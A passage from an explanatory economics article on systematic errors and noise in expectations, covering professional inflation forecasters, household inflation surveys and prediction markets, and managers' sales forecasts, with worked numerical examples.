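slope of forecasts on outcomes = 1/4 = 0.25.

For instance, suppose the forecast is 1% or 3% and the surprise adds or subtracts 1.73 points, with all four combinations equally likely. Inflation can then be −0.73%, 1.27%, 2.73% or 4.73%. The forecast is always 3% when inflation turns out to be 4.73%, and 1% when it turns out to be −0.73%. The forecasters miss both extremes every time, but inflation still averages exactly 3% after a forecast of 3%.

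Choosing years by their outcome selects the years with large surprises. Forecasts leave out these surprises, so they should vary less than outcomes. Muth used this regression effect to explain why people appeared to understate price changes.

It is easy to mistake a central bank's reliance on its inflation target for bias. According to Seong and Lee, a 2024 study of the European Central Bank, the Bank of England and the Federal Reserve regressed forecasts on inflation targets and actual inflation, and concluded that targets mainly drove the medium-term forecasts. An unbiased bank would produce the same result if it could foresee little beyond its own success in reaching the target.

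Seong and Lee mostly avoid the problem by sorting on inflation at the time of the forecast instead of on the outcome. But they use inflation for the whole quarter in which the bank published, including the part after publication. The one-quarter-ahead forecasts also cover that quarter, so a little of the regression effect may remain.

### Separating noise from lasting disagreement

If one economist forecasts 3% inflation and another 2%, one of them may be guessing carelessly, or they may hold different views about what an oil price rise does to inflation. A single survey can't show which. Juodis and Kučinskas use panel data, which record the same people's forecasts over many surveys. In the simplest version of their method, they fit each person's forecasts to the current and earlier consensus. If an economist's forecasts tend to follow the line 0.5 + 1.2 × consensus, she should forecast 3.5%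 when the consensus is 2.5%. If she forecasts 3.9% instead, the extra 0.4 percentage points are noise, while her usual distance from the consensus is lasting disagreement. Their fuller method allows for several common influences on forecasts and lets people respond to them differently.

They then divide a forecaster's mean squared error into four parts:

mean squared error = (average error)² + conditional bias + variance of noise + irreducible error.

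Irreducible error comes from events that nobody could foresee. It is estimated as the part of the consensus errors that earlier data could not have predicted. Conditional bias is what remains after subtracting the other three parts.

The results cover quarterly GDP price inflation at an annual rate, from 1968 to 2019. "Bias" in the table combines the average error with conditional bias, and the last column can be calculated from the others.

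| Quarters ahead | Individual mean squared error | Bias | Noise | Irreducible | Consensus mean squared error | Bias in consensus | Share of consensus's advantage due to less noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.53 | 37% | 33% | 30% | 1.17 | 10% | 49% |
| 1 | 4.46 | 31% | 34% | 35% | 1.99 | 23% | 62% |
| 2 | 5.12 | 34% | 30% | 36% | 2.55 | 27% | 60% |
| 3 | 6.42 | 57% | 12% | 31% | 2.98 | 34% | 22% |
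| 4 | 7.50 | 53% | 17% | 30% | 3.55 | 38% | 33% |

Juodis and Kučinskas report that noise makes up 10 to 30% of the mean squared error of individual forecasts, similar in size to bias. This holds for forecasts up to two quarters ahead, but at longer horizons bias is three to five times as large as noise. Noise is smaller at those horizons partly because the method allowed for more common influences there, which left less unexplained.

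One quarter ahead, an individual forecaster's mean squared error of 4.46 consists of about 1.40 of bias, 1.52 of noise and 1.54 of irreducible error. The consensus error is 1.99. Averaging removed all the noise, which accounts for 62% of the improvement at this horizon and roughly 20 to 60% across horizons. The rest came from a fall in bias from 1.40 to 0.45. Some forecasters regularly err in one direction and others in the opposite one, so much of their bias cancels, as it did for the shoppers who bought detergent and those who didn't.

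For economic models, the bias left in the consensus matters most. Almost all of it is conditional, since the forecasts' average errors were at most about 0.1 points, which adds only 0.01 when squared. The conditional part grows with the horizon because the consensus reacts too weakly to news about the more distant future. However, these estimates rely on hindsight, since Juodis and Kučinskas found the predictable pattern in the errors after they had all occurred.

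### Regressing errors on revisions

A weak reaction to news leaves a trace. If forecasters raise their forecasts too little after bad news about inflation, then upward revisions will tend to precede inflation above the forecast. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, turned this into a test:

x − F(now) = α + β[F(now) − F(last quarter)] + error,

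where both forecasts are consensus forecasts of the same future inflation rate. A positive β means underreaction, a negative β means overreaction, and if everyone has full information and uses it well, β is 0.

Coibion and Gorodnichenko's 2010 draft shows how rational forecasters can produce a positive slope. Suppose a fraction λ of them receive no new information in a given quarter and keep their old forecasts, while the rest move to the best available forecast, E. The consensus is then

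F(now) = (1 − λ)E + λF(last quarter).

The outcome is E plus an unforeseeable surprise. Solving for E and subtracting the consensus from the outcome gives

x − F(now) = [λ/(1 − λ)] × [F(now) − F(last quarter)] + surprise.

If everyone expected 2% inflation and news now justifies a forecast of 4%, but only half of them have heard it, the consensus rises to 3%. Inflation then averages 4%, so the consensus has moved by 1 point and is still 1 point too low. The slope is therefore 1, which matches the formula for λ = 0.5.

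According to Bordalo and colleagues, the 2015 article found a slope of 1.2 for GDP price inflation three quarters ahead. That implies a λ of about 0.55, so a forecaster would update every 2.2 quarters on average, or every six to seven months. The same slope arises if all forecasters update every quarter from imprecise information, so it doesn't require professionals to ignore inflation news for half a year, which would seem odd. Under this interpretation, 1 − λ is the weight they sensibly give to the latest information.

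Muth's farmers were in this situation when only half had heard about the new seed. Coibion and Gorodnichenko's draft supports the explanation with cases in which the news was impossible to miss. Forecasters showed no important sluggishness shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they became less sluggish a few quarters into recessions. The explanation is less convincing because forecasters can see the consensus in the survey's public results and could learn from other people's revisions.

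### A consensus that underreacts, made of people who overreact

If information is the whole explanation, a forecaster's own revisions should not predict his errors. Bordalo and colleagues tested this by regressing errors on revisions for 22 series of forecasts from two surveys. The slope for the consensus forecast was positive in 17 series, as Coibion and Gorodnichenko would expect, but the slope for individual forecasters was negative in 14, which means that individuals usually revised too far.

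For inflation, the pattern depends on the measure:

| Inflation forecast | Consensus slope | Individual slope |
|---|---|---|
| GDP prices, coming year (Bordalo and colleagues) | 1.41 | 0.18 |
| Consumer prices, coming year (Bordalo and colleagues) | 0.29 | −0.19 |
| GDP prices, one quarter ahead (Juodis and Kučinskas) | 0.35 | −0.34 |
| GDP prices, three quarters ahead (Juodis and Kučinskas) | 1.15 | −0.32 |

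The 0.18 could be due to chance, so Bordalo and colleagues did not find that individuals over- or underreacted in forecasting year-ahead GDP price inflation. Of the series they studied, this is the closest to the one that started the debate.

The two slopes can have opposite signs because private errors cancel in the consensus. Suppose everyone expects inflation to stay unchanged, and each forecaster then receives a private signal equal to the coming change plus his own error. The changes and the errors have the same variance, so the best forecast of the change is half the signal. Suppose also that forecasters react 50% too strongly, as Bordalo and colleagues estimate, so each forecasts a change equal to three quarters of his signal.

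A forecaster whose signal shows a rise of 4 points raises his forecast by 3. After such signals, the true rise averages 2, so his error averages −1 on a revision of 3, a slope of −0.33. In a quarter when inflation is about to rise by 2 points, signals average 2 because the private errors cancel, so the consensus rises by 1.5. The consensus is then half a point too low, which gives a slope of 0.5/1.5, or +0.33. These values are close to the one-quarter-ahead slopes that Juodis and Kučinskas found.

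Each forecaster gives too much weight to his own signal and none to anyone else's. If each corrected his overreaction and adjusted his forecast by only half his signal, the consensus would rise by 1 point instead of 1.5 and miss by 1 point instead of 0.5. In this example, their cognitive bias makes the average forecast more accurate. An economist who put the measured individual overreaction into a model with one typical forecaster would get the direction of the average error wrong.

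Other explanations fit some of the same facts. Taipliadis (2024), in *Heterogeneous Responses to Signals and the Predictability of Forecast Errors*, argues that people underweight public news and overweight private information, though the evidence comes from forecasts of company revenues. Jeff Fuhrer disputes that individuals overreact. In surveys of American and European professionals and of American consumers, he found that individuals significantly underreact to new information when they revise their forecasts.

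### Could survey mistakes look like overreaction?

Suppose an economist believes inflation will be 3%, as she did last quarter, but types 4%. Her recorded forecast has risen by 1 point and will turn out 1 point too high on average. A regression would count this as overreaction, although her beliefs never changed. If such slips have variance s² and are unrelated from one quarter to the next, they produce a slope of

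−s²/(variance of revisions)

even when people's true beliefs are rational. In the consensus, slips average out like other noise.

Juodis and Kučinskas calculated how large the slips would have to be to fully explain the individual slopes. One quarter ahead, the slips would need a standard deviation of 0.82 points, against 0.99 for all the noise in the forecasts, so they would have to make up about two thirds of the noise variance. Three quarters ahead, they would have to exceed all the measured noise. Since noise probably has several sources, Juodis and Kučinskas consider the overreaction robust.

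That seems a little generous for forecasts one quarter ahead. The same article also fits a standard model of rational forecasters with imprecise information, which matches the data only if about half the noise is measurement error. That much measurement error would by itself produce a slope of about −0.25, most of the observed −0.34. Some overreaction would remain, but much less.

Bordalo and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by comparing the error at one horizon with the revision at another, so that a slip in a single answer could not affect both. The slopes were still strongly negative across their series. However, a slip repeated in all of a forecaster's answers would still affect both the error and the revision. Bordalo and colleagues also removed extreme forecasts and measured inflation over a full year, so slips probably affect their estimates less than those of Juodis and Kučinskas.

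### Could forecasters have known?

A pattern in past forecast errors is evidence against rational expectations only if people could have recognised it in time. In *The Irrelevance of Tests for Bias in Series of Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Webb (1987) gave several reasons why they might not have. Official statisticians revise their figures, so a researcher may compare old forecasts with data that nobody had at the time. In the 1970s, the first official estimates of inflation were biased predictors of the final ones.

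The standard test can also fail when a series wanders without returning to any fixed level. Webb simulated 1,000 such series of 100 observations each and forecast each value with the previous one, which is the best possible forecast. The Mincer-Zarnowitz test wrongly found bias in 189 of the series, when about 50 would be expected at the usual 5% threshold. Rare events can also make an unbiased forecast look biased. If there is a 10% chance each year that inflation will be 12% instead of 2%, the unbiased forecast is 3%, which is one point too high in every year that inflation stays at 2%.

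Webb's most useful check was to correct the forecasts using only information available at the time. Inflation forecasts by the firm Wharton Econometrics from 1970 to 1984 had failed the Mincer-Zarnowitz test. Webb estimated the correction from the first 25 forecasts, applied it to the next one, and repeated the process as each new outcome arrived. The 32 corrected forecasts were slightly less accurate than the originals. Taipliadis cites similar results from 2023 for the newer test. Revisions predicted macroeconomic forecast errors poorly outside the data used to estimate the slope. Seong and Lee had more success with the Bank of Korea's forecasts. The errors tended to persist, and adjusting each forecast for the latest error consistently improved accuracy.

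Such persistence can arise even when forecasters learn carefully. Suppose inflation drops permanently from 6% to 2%, but earlier drops often reversed, so forecasters move only halfway towards each new figure. Their forecasts are 6%, 4%, 3% and 2.5%, and their errors (inflation minus forecast) are −4, −2, −1 and −0.5 percentage points. Each revision is followed by an error of the same size and sign, so the Coibion-Gorodnichenko slope is 1. Only someone who knew that the drop was permanent could have done better. Still, while the shared error lasts, wages and prices set on those forecasts will be too high.

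Learners can also underreact at first and overreact later. Cai (2025), in *Explaining the Macroeconomic Inertia Puzzle*, finds this delayed overreaction in forecasts of output after news of an oil shortage. Forecasters expect output to stay near its current level. If it falls by 1%, then 3%, and then recovers, they foresee neither the deeper fall nor the recovery. A regression with one slope for all dates mixes the two mistakes and may show little of either.

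Cai then replaced rational expectations with the average survey forecasts in models of households with unequal incomes and wealth. The models reproduced the slow response of consumer spending to shocks, which economists often explain by assuming that people are slow to change their habits. Even a temporary conditional bias in the average forecast may therefore affect the whole economy.

### A bias that comes and goes

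The underreaction in inflation forecasts may have occurred mainly in the 1970s. In *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?*, Tabor describes research with the economist Roman Frydman that estimated the Coibion-Gorodnichenko slope separately by period. The slope was 1.12 in the 1970s and 0.07 from 1980 to 2019. It was positive again in 2020 and 2021, but that estimate is based on eight observations. When they used a statistical procedure to choose the dates, the slope was significantly positive only from 1972 to early 1974.

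The estimate for the 1970s is too imprecise to show by itself that the slope changed. The later estimate is more informative because it uses 160 quarters and has a standard error of 0.14, which makes a slope near 1.2 very unlikely for those forty years. In Coibion and Gorodnichenko's draft, by contrast, forecasters became less sluggish until about 1983 and more sluggish afterwards, as a calmer economy gave them less reason to pay attention. The two accounts can't both be right about inflation after 1983, although the draft also uses forecasts of other variables.

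Frydman and Tabor argue that rational people can't foresee how the inflation process will change, so their forecast errors will show patterns that appear and disappear. This is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis of rationality hard to reject, because almost any pattern that doesn't last would fit it. A model with a fixed rate of underreaction, estimated from the whole survey, would have described the 1970s fairly well but most of the following forty years badly.

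### Saying one thing and believing another

Forecasters may also report something other than their true expectation. In a contest where only the most accurate entrant wins, forecasters can improve their chances by exaggerating their private information to stand out. A forecaster who fears being wrong alone will stay close to the others. *Analyst Forecast Biases and the Cost of Wishful Thinking* (Banerjee, Gondhi and Zhao, 2026) shows that this makes both individual and consensus forecasts underreact. A central bank may adjust its forecast to show confidence that it will meet its target.

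If incentives explain the errors, the expectations behind people's decisions could be unbiased even though the published forecasts are not. But the Survey of Professional Forecasters is anonymous, which weakens concerns about reputation, and Coibion and Gorodnichenko found similar underreaction among consumers, who have no forecasting reputation to protect. Average errors in inflation forecasts are also near zero, which would not be the case if forecasters minded erring in one direction more than the other and skewed their forecasts to avoid it.

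Prediction markets give traders a financial reason to bet according to their true beliefs. On the American exchange Kalshi, a contract might pay a dollar if monthly consumer price inflation exceeds 0.3%. If that contract costs 40 cents and the one for 0.2% costs 70 cents, traders put the chance of inflation between 0.2% and 0.3% at roughly 30%. Angelini (2026), in *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs*, used such prices to reconstruct the traders' probability distribution before each inflation release, and compared its mean with the consensus in a Reuters poll of economists.

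When inflation came in above the previous consensus, the market's mean did not rise above the new consensus, as it should have if traders thought the economists were slow to learn from surprises. For each point of past surprise, the gap between the two changed by −0.02 points, with a standard error of 0.11. Traders can read the poll and may share its mistakes, so this doesn't prove that the consensus is unbiased, but it suggests that people with money at stake saw no simple correction to make, at least for forecasts a month or less ahead.

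The surprises did change the rest of the distribution. When inflation had exceeded the consensus by 0.1 points, traders saw a chance of inflation above 0.3% the next month that was about 4.7 percentage points higher, even when the new consensus was the same. In 30 cases, the market's mean an hour before the release was within 0.05 points of the consensus, but traders saw an unusually high risk of inflation above 0.4%. Inflation exceeded that level in half of those cases. Someone who looked only at the average forecast would have missed the risk, like the household that expected the right mortgage rate but saw no danger of a higher one.

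## Household inflation expectations: an average that runs too high

Professional forecasters' average error on inflation was close to zero. Households do much worse, and their guesses matter more in most models because households decide how much to spend and what pay to ask for. *What Do the Data Tell Us About Inflation Expectations?* (D'Acunto, Malmendier and Weber, 2022) describes household expectations as biased upwards, widely dispersed and volatile.

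Much of the American evidence comes from two monthly surveys. The University of Michigan began its Surveys of Consumers in 1946 and interviews about 500 people a month. Interviewers ask whether prices in general will go up, go down or stay the same over the next twelve months, and then by what percentage. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed) started its Survey of Consumer Expectations in 2013 and asks roughly 1,300 heads of household whether they expect inflation or deflation, and how much.

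### How large is the bias?

Weber's *Subjective Inflation Expectations and Monetary Policy Communication* reports that, in the New York Fed survey between 2013 and 2018, men expected inflation of about 4% on average and women expected more than 6%. Actual inflation averaged less than 2%. On average, men therefore overestimated inflation by about 2 percentage points and women by about 4.

Bad luck is an unlikely explanation. If unforeseeable changes in annual inflation had a standard deviation of 1 point in those calm years, their average over six years would have a standard deviation of about 0.4 points. The households' average errors were five to ten times that.

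Households also disagree far more than professionals do. *Why Survey-Based Subjective Expectations are Meaningful and Important* (D'Acunto and Weber, 2024) reports that the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles of answers to the New York Fed's survey reached 15 percentage points. On average, Black Americans and people with lower incomes or less education expected higher inflation, and older people usually did too. Most of these differences arise because some groups contain more people who give very high answers.

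Many people don't know what inflation rate the central bank is aiming for. Weber and two colleagues asked 25,000 Americans in 2018 what average rate the Federal Reserve was trying to achieve. Fewer than 20% said around 2%, the actual target, and almost 40% said more than 10%.

### Why the mean exceeds the median

Suppose five households expect inflation of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 15%. The median is 3% and the mean is 5%. If the last household expected 30% instead, the mean would rise to 8% but the median would stay at 3%. Real answers are skewed in the same way, because someone with little idea of the inflation rate is much more likely to guess 15% than −10%.

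In the New York Fed survey, D'Acunto and Weber put the median about 2.24 points below the mean. The mean was roughly 5% for 2013 to 2018, which implies a median near 3%, still about a point too high. The skew therefore accounts for most of the bias in the mean, but probably not all.

Whether an economist should use the mean depends on how households behave. If every household changes its spending in proportion to the inflation rate it expects, total spending depends on the mean. But if a household that answers 15% behaves much like one that answers 5%, the mean overstates the bias that affects spending.

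The wording of the question also affects the answers. The New York Fed asks for a single number and also for the probability that inflation will fall in each of several ranges. According to D'Acunto and colleagues, the mean from the single numbers is about 2 percentage points higher than the mean from the probabilities. The ranges are centred on zero, narrower near zero, and open-ended beyond 12% in either direction, which may make low numbers seem more plausible. Michigan's interviewers ask anyone who answers above 5% whether the answer is correct, which may lead people to lower it. D'Acunto and Weber think this makes the Michigan figures biased and probably invalid.

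The two ways of asking produce answers that differ by 2 points, which is as large as the men's entire bias. The surveys are therefore much better evidence that households expect too much inflation than of the size of the error.

### Prices people see in shops

Most people don't get their idea of inflation from official statistics. In a 2016 survey of about 43,000 Americans, participants ranked their own shopping as the most important source, ahead of family and friends, television and newspapers. In April 2023, when inflation was much higher, about 45% of Americans in another survey called their shopping and energy bills very important sources, while only 17% cited newspapers.

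Weber and his colleagues compared these beliefs with what people had paid. They calculated a separate inflation rate for each of about 50,000 households in a panel that records purchases. Households with the highest rates over the previous year expected general inflation to be 0.7 percentage points higher than those with the lowest rates did. They were not sensibly forecasting their own costs, because most grocery price changes soon reverse and a household's past inflation rate did not predict its future one.

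The study also found that people give more weight to price rises than to equally large price cuts. Suppose a shopper spends the same amount on coffee and eggs, and coffee goes up by 10% while eggs go down by 10%. The average change is zero, but if the rise counts twice as much in her mind, she perceives an average change of (2 × 10 − 10)/3, or about 3.3%. Differences in the price changes shoppers see could cancel out across shoppers, but if they all weigh prices this way, they will all overestimate inflation, even if they buy different things. The overestimate is larger when prices fluctuate more.

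Shopping may also explain why women expect higher inflation than men. Weber's team surveyed the male and female heads of the same households, so both had the same income, housing and family. Women still expected higher inflation, but only in households where the man never bought groceries. Where men did at least some of the shopping, they expected higher inflation too, which closed the gap. A general difference between the sexes would not have produced this pattern, though men who shop may differ from other men in ways the survey didn't measure.

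The measured effect of grocery prices is small compared with the bias. The gap between the households with the highest and lowest inflation rates is 0.7 points, whereas the average expectation was 2 to 4 points too high. The purchase records cover only about a quarter of household spending, so the full effect of the prices people see could be larger.

### Memories of past prices

People who think inflation has been high also tend to expect high inflation. The economist Lars Jonung documented this in Sweden in 1981, and D’Acunto and Weber describe the relationship as tight. People who misjudge past inflation can therefore misjudge future inflation too. If milk has gone up from $3.00 to $3.09, the increase is 3%, but a shopper who remembers paying $2.80 will think it was about 10%.

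Errors in remembering old prices would largely cancel out if people overestimated those prices as often as they underestimated them. But people pay more attention to price rises, which is a reason to doubt that the errors are balanced. However, the relationship between perceived and expected inflation is weak evidence of faulty memory by itself, because someone who knows neither figure may give the same number for both.

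D'Acunto and colleagues review evidence that people who lived through the high inflation of the 1970s kept expecting higher inflation for years afterwards. Suppose a person expects inflation to match its average over her adult life. If she has lived through ten years at 7% and forty at 3%, she expects 3.8%, while someone who has known only the later period expects 3%. The same pattern appears among members of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, so a lack of information can't be the whole explanation.

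This mechanism explains lasting differences between generations better than it explains the total bias. In the example, even the older person's expectation is less than a percentage point too high. The mechanism also implies that the bias will change as younger generations replace older ones, so economists can't safely treat it as constant.

### One year with an energy shock

A single year can reveal little about whether household forecasts usually run too high. In September 2025, the median household in the New York Fed (2025) survey expected inflation of 3.4% over the next twelve months. Prices then rose 3.7% in the year to September 2026, so the median forecast was 0.3 points too low. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, prices had risen 2.9% in the year to August 2025, and a forecast that inflation would stay at that rate would have been 0.8 points too low.

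It would be easy to conclude that households had been good forecasters, or even that they had expected too little inflation. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that energy prices rose 20.4% over those twelve months, while food rose 2.5% and everything else 2.6%. Energy made up 7.6% of the index in September 2026, after the price rise, which implies a share of about 6.6% a year earlier. Its contribution to inflation was therefore

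0.066 × 20.4 ≈ 1.3 percentage points.

Energy prices rose steeply in the spring of 2026 after a conflict with Iran began, which households could not have foreseen in September 2025. If energy prices had risen by only 2.6%, overall inflation would have been about 2.6%, and households would have overestimated it by 0.8 points instead of underestimating it by 0.3.

A second year of data helps only a little. As investingLive reported, the New York Fed's median expectation in August 2024 was 3.0%, and prices rose 2.9% over the following year, an error of −0.1 points. The two errors average +0.1 points. Even if annual surprises had a standard deviation of only 1 point, two years of data could easily fail to reveal a bias of a full point. Both forecasts are also medians, and the bias in the mean could be considerably larger.

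The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026) explains that the agency couldn't collect prices in October 2025 because of a lapse in government funding. October 2026 therefore has no official 12-month inflation rate, so economists can't extend the comparison to that month in the usual way.

### A fall of one point in a month

The average expectation can also change quickly. In the Michigan survey, it was 3.4% in February 2026, before the conflict. It rose from 4.0% in August to 4.6% in September (Xinhua, *U.S. consumer sentiment slips in September, inflation expectations rise*, 2026) and was 4.7% in October. It then fell to 4.3% in early November (Petrov, *US Consumer Mood Rises to 51 in November*, 2026), 3.7% in the final November figure (Santos, *US Inflation Fear Eases to 3.7% in November*, 2026), and 3.5% in early December (Reuters, *US consumer sentiment improves further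 in early December*, 2026).

Noise is unlikely to explain the fall from 4.7 to 3.7%. A gap of 15 points between the 10th and 90th percentiles implies a standard deviation of about 6 points if the answers follow a bell curve. The mean of 500 such answers has a standard error of 6/√500, or 0.27 points, and the change between two monthly means has a standard error of 0.38. The fall of 1 point is more than two and a half times that, so people evidently lowered their expectations together.

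They may have been reacting to oil prices. Brent crude, an international benchmark, fell from about $98 to $90 a barrel between the two November readings. But cheaper oil today does not necessarily mean lower inflation over the next year, which depends on how prices change from now on. A change in energy prices that has already happened is part of past inflation.

The jump in September illustrates the difference. Energy makes up about 7.6% of the price index. For energy alone to justify raising the forecast from 4.0 to 4.6%, households would have to expect energy prices to rise about 8 percentage points more over the coming year than they had expected in August. Some may have expected this, since people often extrapolate, or expect recent changes to continue more than those changes do. Others may have reasoned, sensibly, that expensive fuel would gradually raise delivery costs and air fares.

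The New York Fed survey partly separates these possibilities. Its median expectation rose from 3.0% in February 2026 to 3.4% in March, according to Trading Economics' *US Consumer Inflation Expectations Rise in September*. The expected increase in gasoline prices rose from 4.1% to 9.4%. Gasoline has a weight of roughly 4%, so the extra 5.3 points would add about 0.2 points to overall inflation, half of the rise in the median. So households expected gasoline prices to keep climbing, and they also seem to have expected other prices to rise faster.

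These swings matter for models of saving and spending. Suppose a savings account pays 4%. Someone who expects 4.7% inflation thinks money in the account will lose 0.7% of its purchasing power over the year, while someone who expects 3.7% thinks it will gain 0.3%. In the standard model, this one-point fall in expected inflation makes saving more attractive by the same amount as a one-point rise in the interest rate. A constant bias would be easier to correct, because an economist could subtract the same amount every month.

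### Do partisan biases cancel?

Americans' views of the economy depend partly on their politics, and supporters of the president's party are often more optimistic than its opponents. Their opposite errors could cancel in the average, as they did for the shoppers who bought detergent and those who didn't, but one side may be further from the truth than the other.

*National Estimates Continue to Align With Views of Independents*, a May 2026 report from the Michigan survey, offers some evidence that partisan differences roughly balance. If the national average equals the average among independents, then Democrats' and Republicans' departures from that average must offset each other. But independents buy the same groceries as everyone else, so they may also expect too much inflation, in which case the national average is too high as well.

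The views of Democrats and Republicans don't always move in opposite directions, either. Xinhua reported that consumer sentiment, a broader measure of how people feel about their finances and the economy, fell among both groups in September 2026. It rose among both in October, but a decline among independents offset the increase, according to the University of Michigan Surveys of Consumers' *Preliminary Results for October 2026* (2026). In early November, it fell among both and rose among independents, according to the Chinese news site 钛媒体 (TMTPost).

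These figures measure sentiment rather than inflation expectations, so they are only indirect evidence. Still, they suggest that a lasting gap between the parties can cancel out in the average, while month-to-month changes in mood do not.

### Should economists ignore the answers?

Many economists have argued that they should. Edward Prescott wrote in 1977 that expectations, like utility, "are not observed", and that surveys could not test rational expectations. Someone who answers a telephone survey loses nothing by being wrong, and may never have thought about the inflation rate before the interviewer asked. The New York Fed's figures for August 2024 partly support this suspicion. The median household expected food to rise by 4.4%, gasoline by 3.6%, rent by 7.3% and medical care by 8.0%, but prices in general by only 3.0%. Medians don't have to add up, and the list leaves out many goods,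 but most people probably hadn't worked out a consistent forecast.

Careless answers can raise the mean rather than cancel out, because wild guesses are mostly high. An economist who treated the mean as the typical household's expectation would then attribute to households a belief that few of them hold.

The answers are not just careless, however, because they predict behaviour. In November 2005, the German government announced that it would raise its consumption tax by 3 percentage points in January 2007. Weber reports that after the announcement, more Germans expected higher inflation and more said it was a good time to buy expensive items. The tax gave people a direct reason to buy early, whatever they thought about overall inflation, so the episode is better evidence that they understood the question than that expectations drive spending.

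Experiments provide stronger evidence. Weber and his colleagues gave some Americans information about inflation and then tracked their spending. Those whose expectations rose because of the information spent more, according to both their own reports and records of their purchases. Because the researchers chose the recipients at random, differences in income or personality can't explain the result.

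Some people act on their expectations more than others. In Finland, Weber's team combined men's answers to a consumer survey with their scores on the army's intelligence test. The lowest-scoring men guessed too high or too low by an average of about 4.5 percentage points, about two and a half times the error of the highest-scoring men. Only men with above-average scores spent more when they expected higher inflation.

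This weakens the case for using the plain survey average in a model. Suppose inflation will be 2%. Half the population expects 3% and acts on it, while the other half answers 7% but spends the same whatever it expects. The average answer is 3 points too high, but the expectation that affects spending is only 1 point too high. The Finnish results don't show how closely real households resemble this example, because they cover only men and measure the size of errors, not their direction.

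Asking households whether they expect inflation to increase, instead of asking for a number, may get closer to the beliefs they use. D'Acunto and colleagues report that in European surveys, the share of households expecting an increase tracks later inflation much more closely than the average numerical forecast, and that it strongly predicts what households buy. Many people seem to have a useful sense of whether prices are rising faster, even when the percentage they give is far too high.

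## Managers' sales forecasts: right on average and still costly

Managers know far more about their own firm's sales than households know about inflation, and American managers' forecasts are roughly right on average. Even so, Barrero (2022), in *The micro and macro of managerial beliefs*, estimates that mistaken beliefs about future sales cost the typical firm at least 2% of its value. He uses the monthly Survey of Business Uncertainty, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta runs with researchers from Chicago and Stanford. Most respondents are chief financial officers.

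### Five scenarios for next year's sales

Each manager names five possible growth rates for the firm's sales over the next four quarters, from lowest to highest, and gives each a probability. Altig, Barrero and colleagues (2019), in *Surveying Business Uncertainty*, designed the question so that managers choose all the numbers themselves. One manager might answer:

| Scenario | Sales growth | Probability |
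|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −4% | 10% |
| Low | 0% | 20% |
| Middle | 4% | 40% |
| High | 8% | 20% |
| Highest | 12% | 10% |

Her forecast is 4%, the probability-weighted average of her scenarios. The same answers show how far off she expects to be. The outer scenarios are 8 points from her forecast and the inner ones are 4 points from it, so her expected miss is 0.2 × 8 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.2 percentage points.

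An earlier version of the study, Barrero's *The Micro and Macro of Managerial Beliefs* (2019), gives detailed results for October 2014 to May 2019. Managers forecast average sales growth of 4.0%, and sales grew 5.4%, so their forecasts were too low by an average of 1.4 points. This mild pessimism may be chance, because it is no longer statistically significant once Barrero allows for events that affect many firms at once.

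But the ranges were far too narrow. Managers' answers implied an average miss of 3.5 points, while the actual average was 18.3. Economists call this overprecision. Rare disasters don't explain it, since managers also underestimated the chance of a 10 to 20 point miss, which is fairly common. Managers who gave wider ranges did make larger errors, so they seem to know whether their business is riskier than others but not how risky it is. Averaging managers' answers doesn't remove this error, because they share it.

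Managers also extrapolated. For each extra point of sales growth in the current quarter, their forecast for the following year was a further 0.2 points too high. Managers whose firm grew 10 points faster than usual would forecast about 2 points too much, and those whose firm grew 10 points slower would forecast about 2 points too little. This conditional bias largely cancels out across firms because some are doing well while others are doing badly.

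Reporting mistakes could exaggerate both problems. If a manager overstates this quarter's sales, recorded growth is too high now and too low over the next year, which looks like extrapolation. Barrero allowed for such mistakes when estimating his model and still found that managers overreact and are too sure of themselves.

### Why errors that cancel still cost money

Suppose every firm would do best with 100 workers. The 100th worker adds $50 more than her wage, and each worker adds $100 less than the one before, so the 101st adds $50 less than his wage. Half the firms overestimate their sales and hire 110 workers, while the other half underestimate theirs and hire 90, so the average firm still hires 100.

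A firm with 110 workers loses 50 + 150 + 250 + … + 950 = $5,000 on the last ten. A firm with 90 misses out on the same $5,000, because the ten workers it didn't hire would have added that much more than their wages. A firm that is d workers away from 100 loses

loss = 50d².

Each firm's loss depends on the square of its error, so errors in opposite directions both lose money. If all the firms had hired 110 workers at the same wage, each would still have lost $5,000. Errors that cancel out across firms therefore cost the owners as much as a shared bias of the same size.

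When the errors cancel across firms, total employment is right, and moving ten workers from each overstaffed firm to an understaffed one would recover the whole loss. When the errors don't cancel, firms try to employ 10% too many people and wages rise. An economist who only wants to predict total hiring can ignore errors that cancel, but an economist who wants to know how much firms produce or earn has to account for them. The same is true of capital, such as machines and buildings.

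### From beliefs to lost value

Barrero's model adds a cost of changing the workforce. Each firm has n workers and a level of profitability z, which rises and falls with demand and costs. Its revenue is

revenue = z × n^0.83,

so 10% more workers bring in about 8% more revenue.

Changes in profitability fade over time. About 85% of an improvement survives to the next quarter, but managers believe 91% does. After a year, a 10% improvement has shrunk to about 5%, whereas managers expect it to still be nearly 7%. They also believe random shocks to profitability are less than 40% of their actual size.

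Each quarter, the manager sees the firm's current profitability and chooses next quarter's workforce. Recruiting, training and layoffs cost money, and the cost rises with the square of the share of workers hired or laid off. Hiring 10% of the workforce in one quarter costs four times as much as hiring 5%. After a good quarter, a manager who expects the improvement to last, and feels sure of it, hires too many people. When the improvement fades, the firm pays again to reduce the workforce.

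Barrero chose the model's parameters to match 19 features of the survey data, including the size of forecast errors and the relationship between forecasts and hiring. The model matched 15 of them to within sampling error. He then replaced the model's biased managers with ones who knew how profitability really behaves.

When a single firm corrects its manager's beliefs about both the size of shocks and how long they last, and wages stay the same, the firm's value rises by 2.1%. Correcting only the belief about size raises it by 1.4%, and correcting only the belief about duration raises it by 0.8%. The published article gives a range of 2.1% to 6.8%, so the usual figure of about 2% is the low end. When every firm makes both corrections, wages adjust too, and consumers gain the equivalent of 0.5% to 2.3% of their consumption.

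The biased managers move workers so readily towards firms that are doing well that, at any given moment, labour is slightly better allocated than under rational managers. But rational managers reallocate 60% less labour, which saves 1.2 percentage points of GDP in adjustment costs. The loss in Barrero's model therefore comes mainly from moving workers back and forth, whereas in the example of 90 and 110 workers it came from having them at the wrong firms. Both costs are quadratic, so they add up across firms even when the forecast errors cancel.

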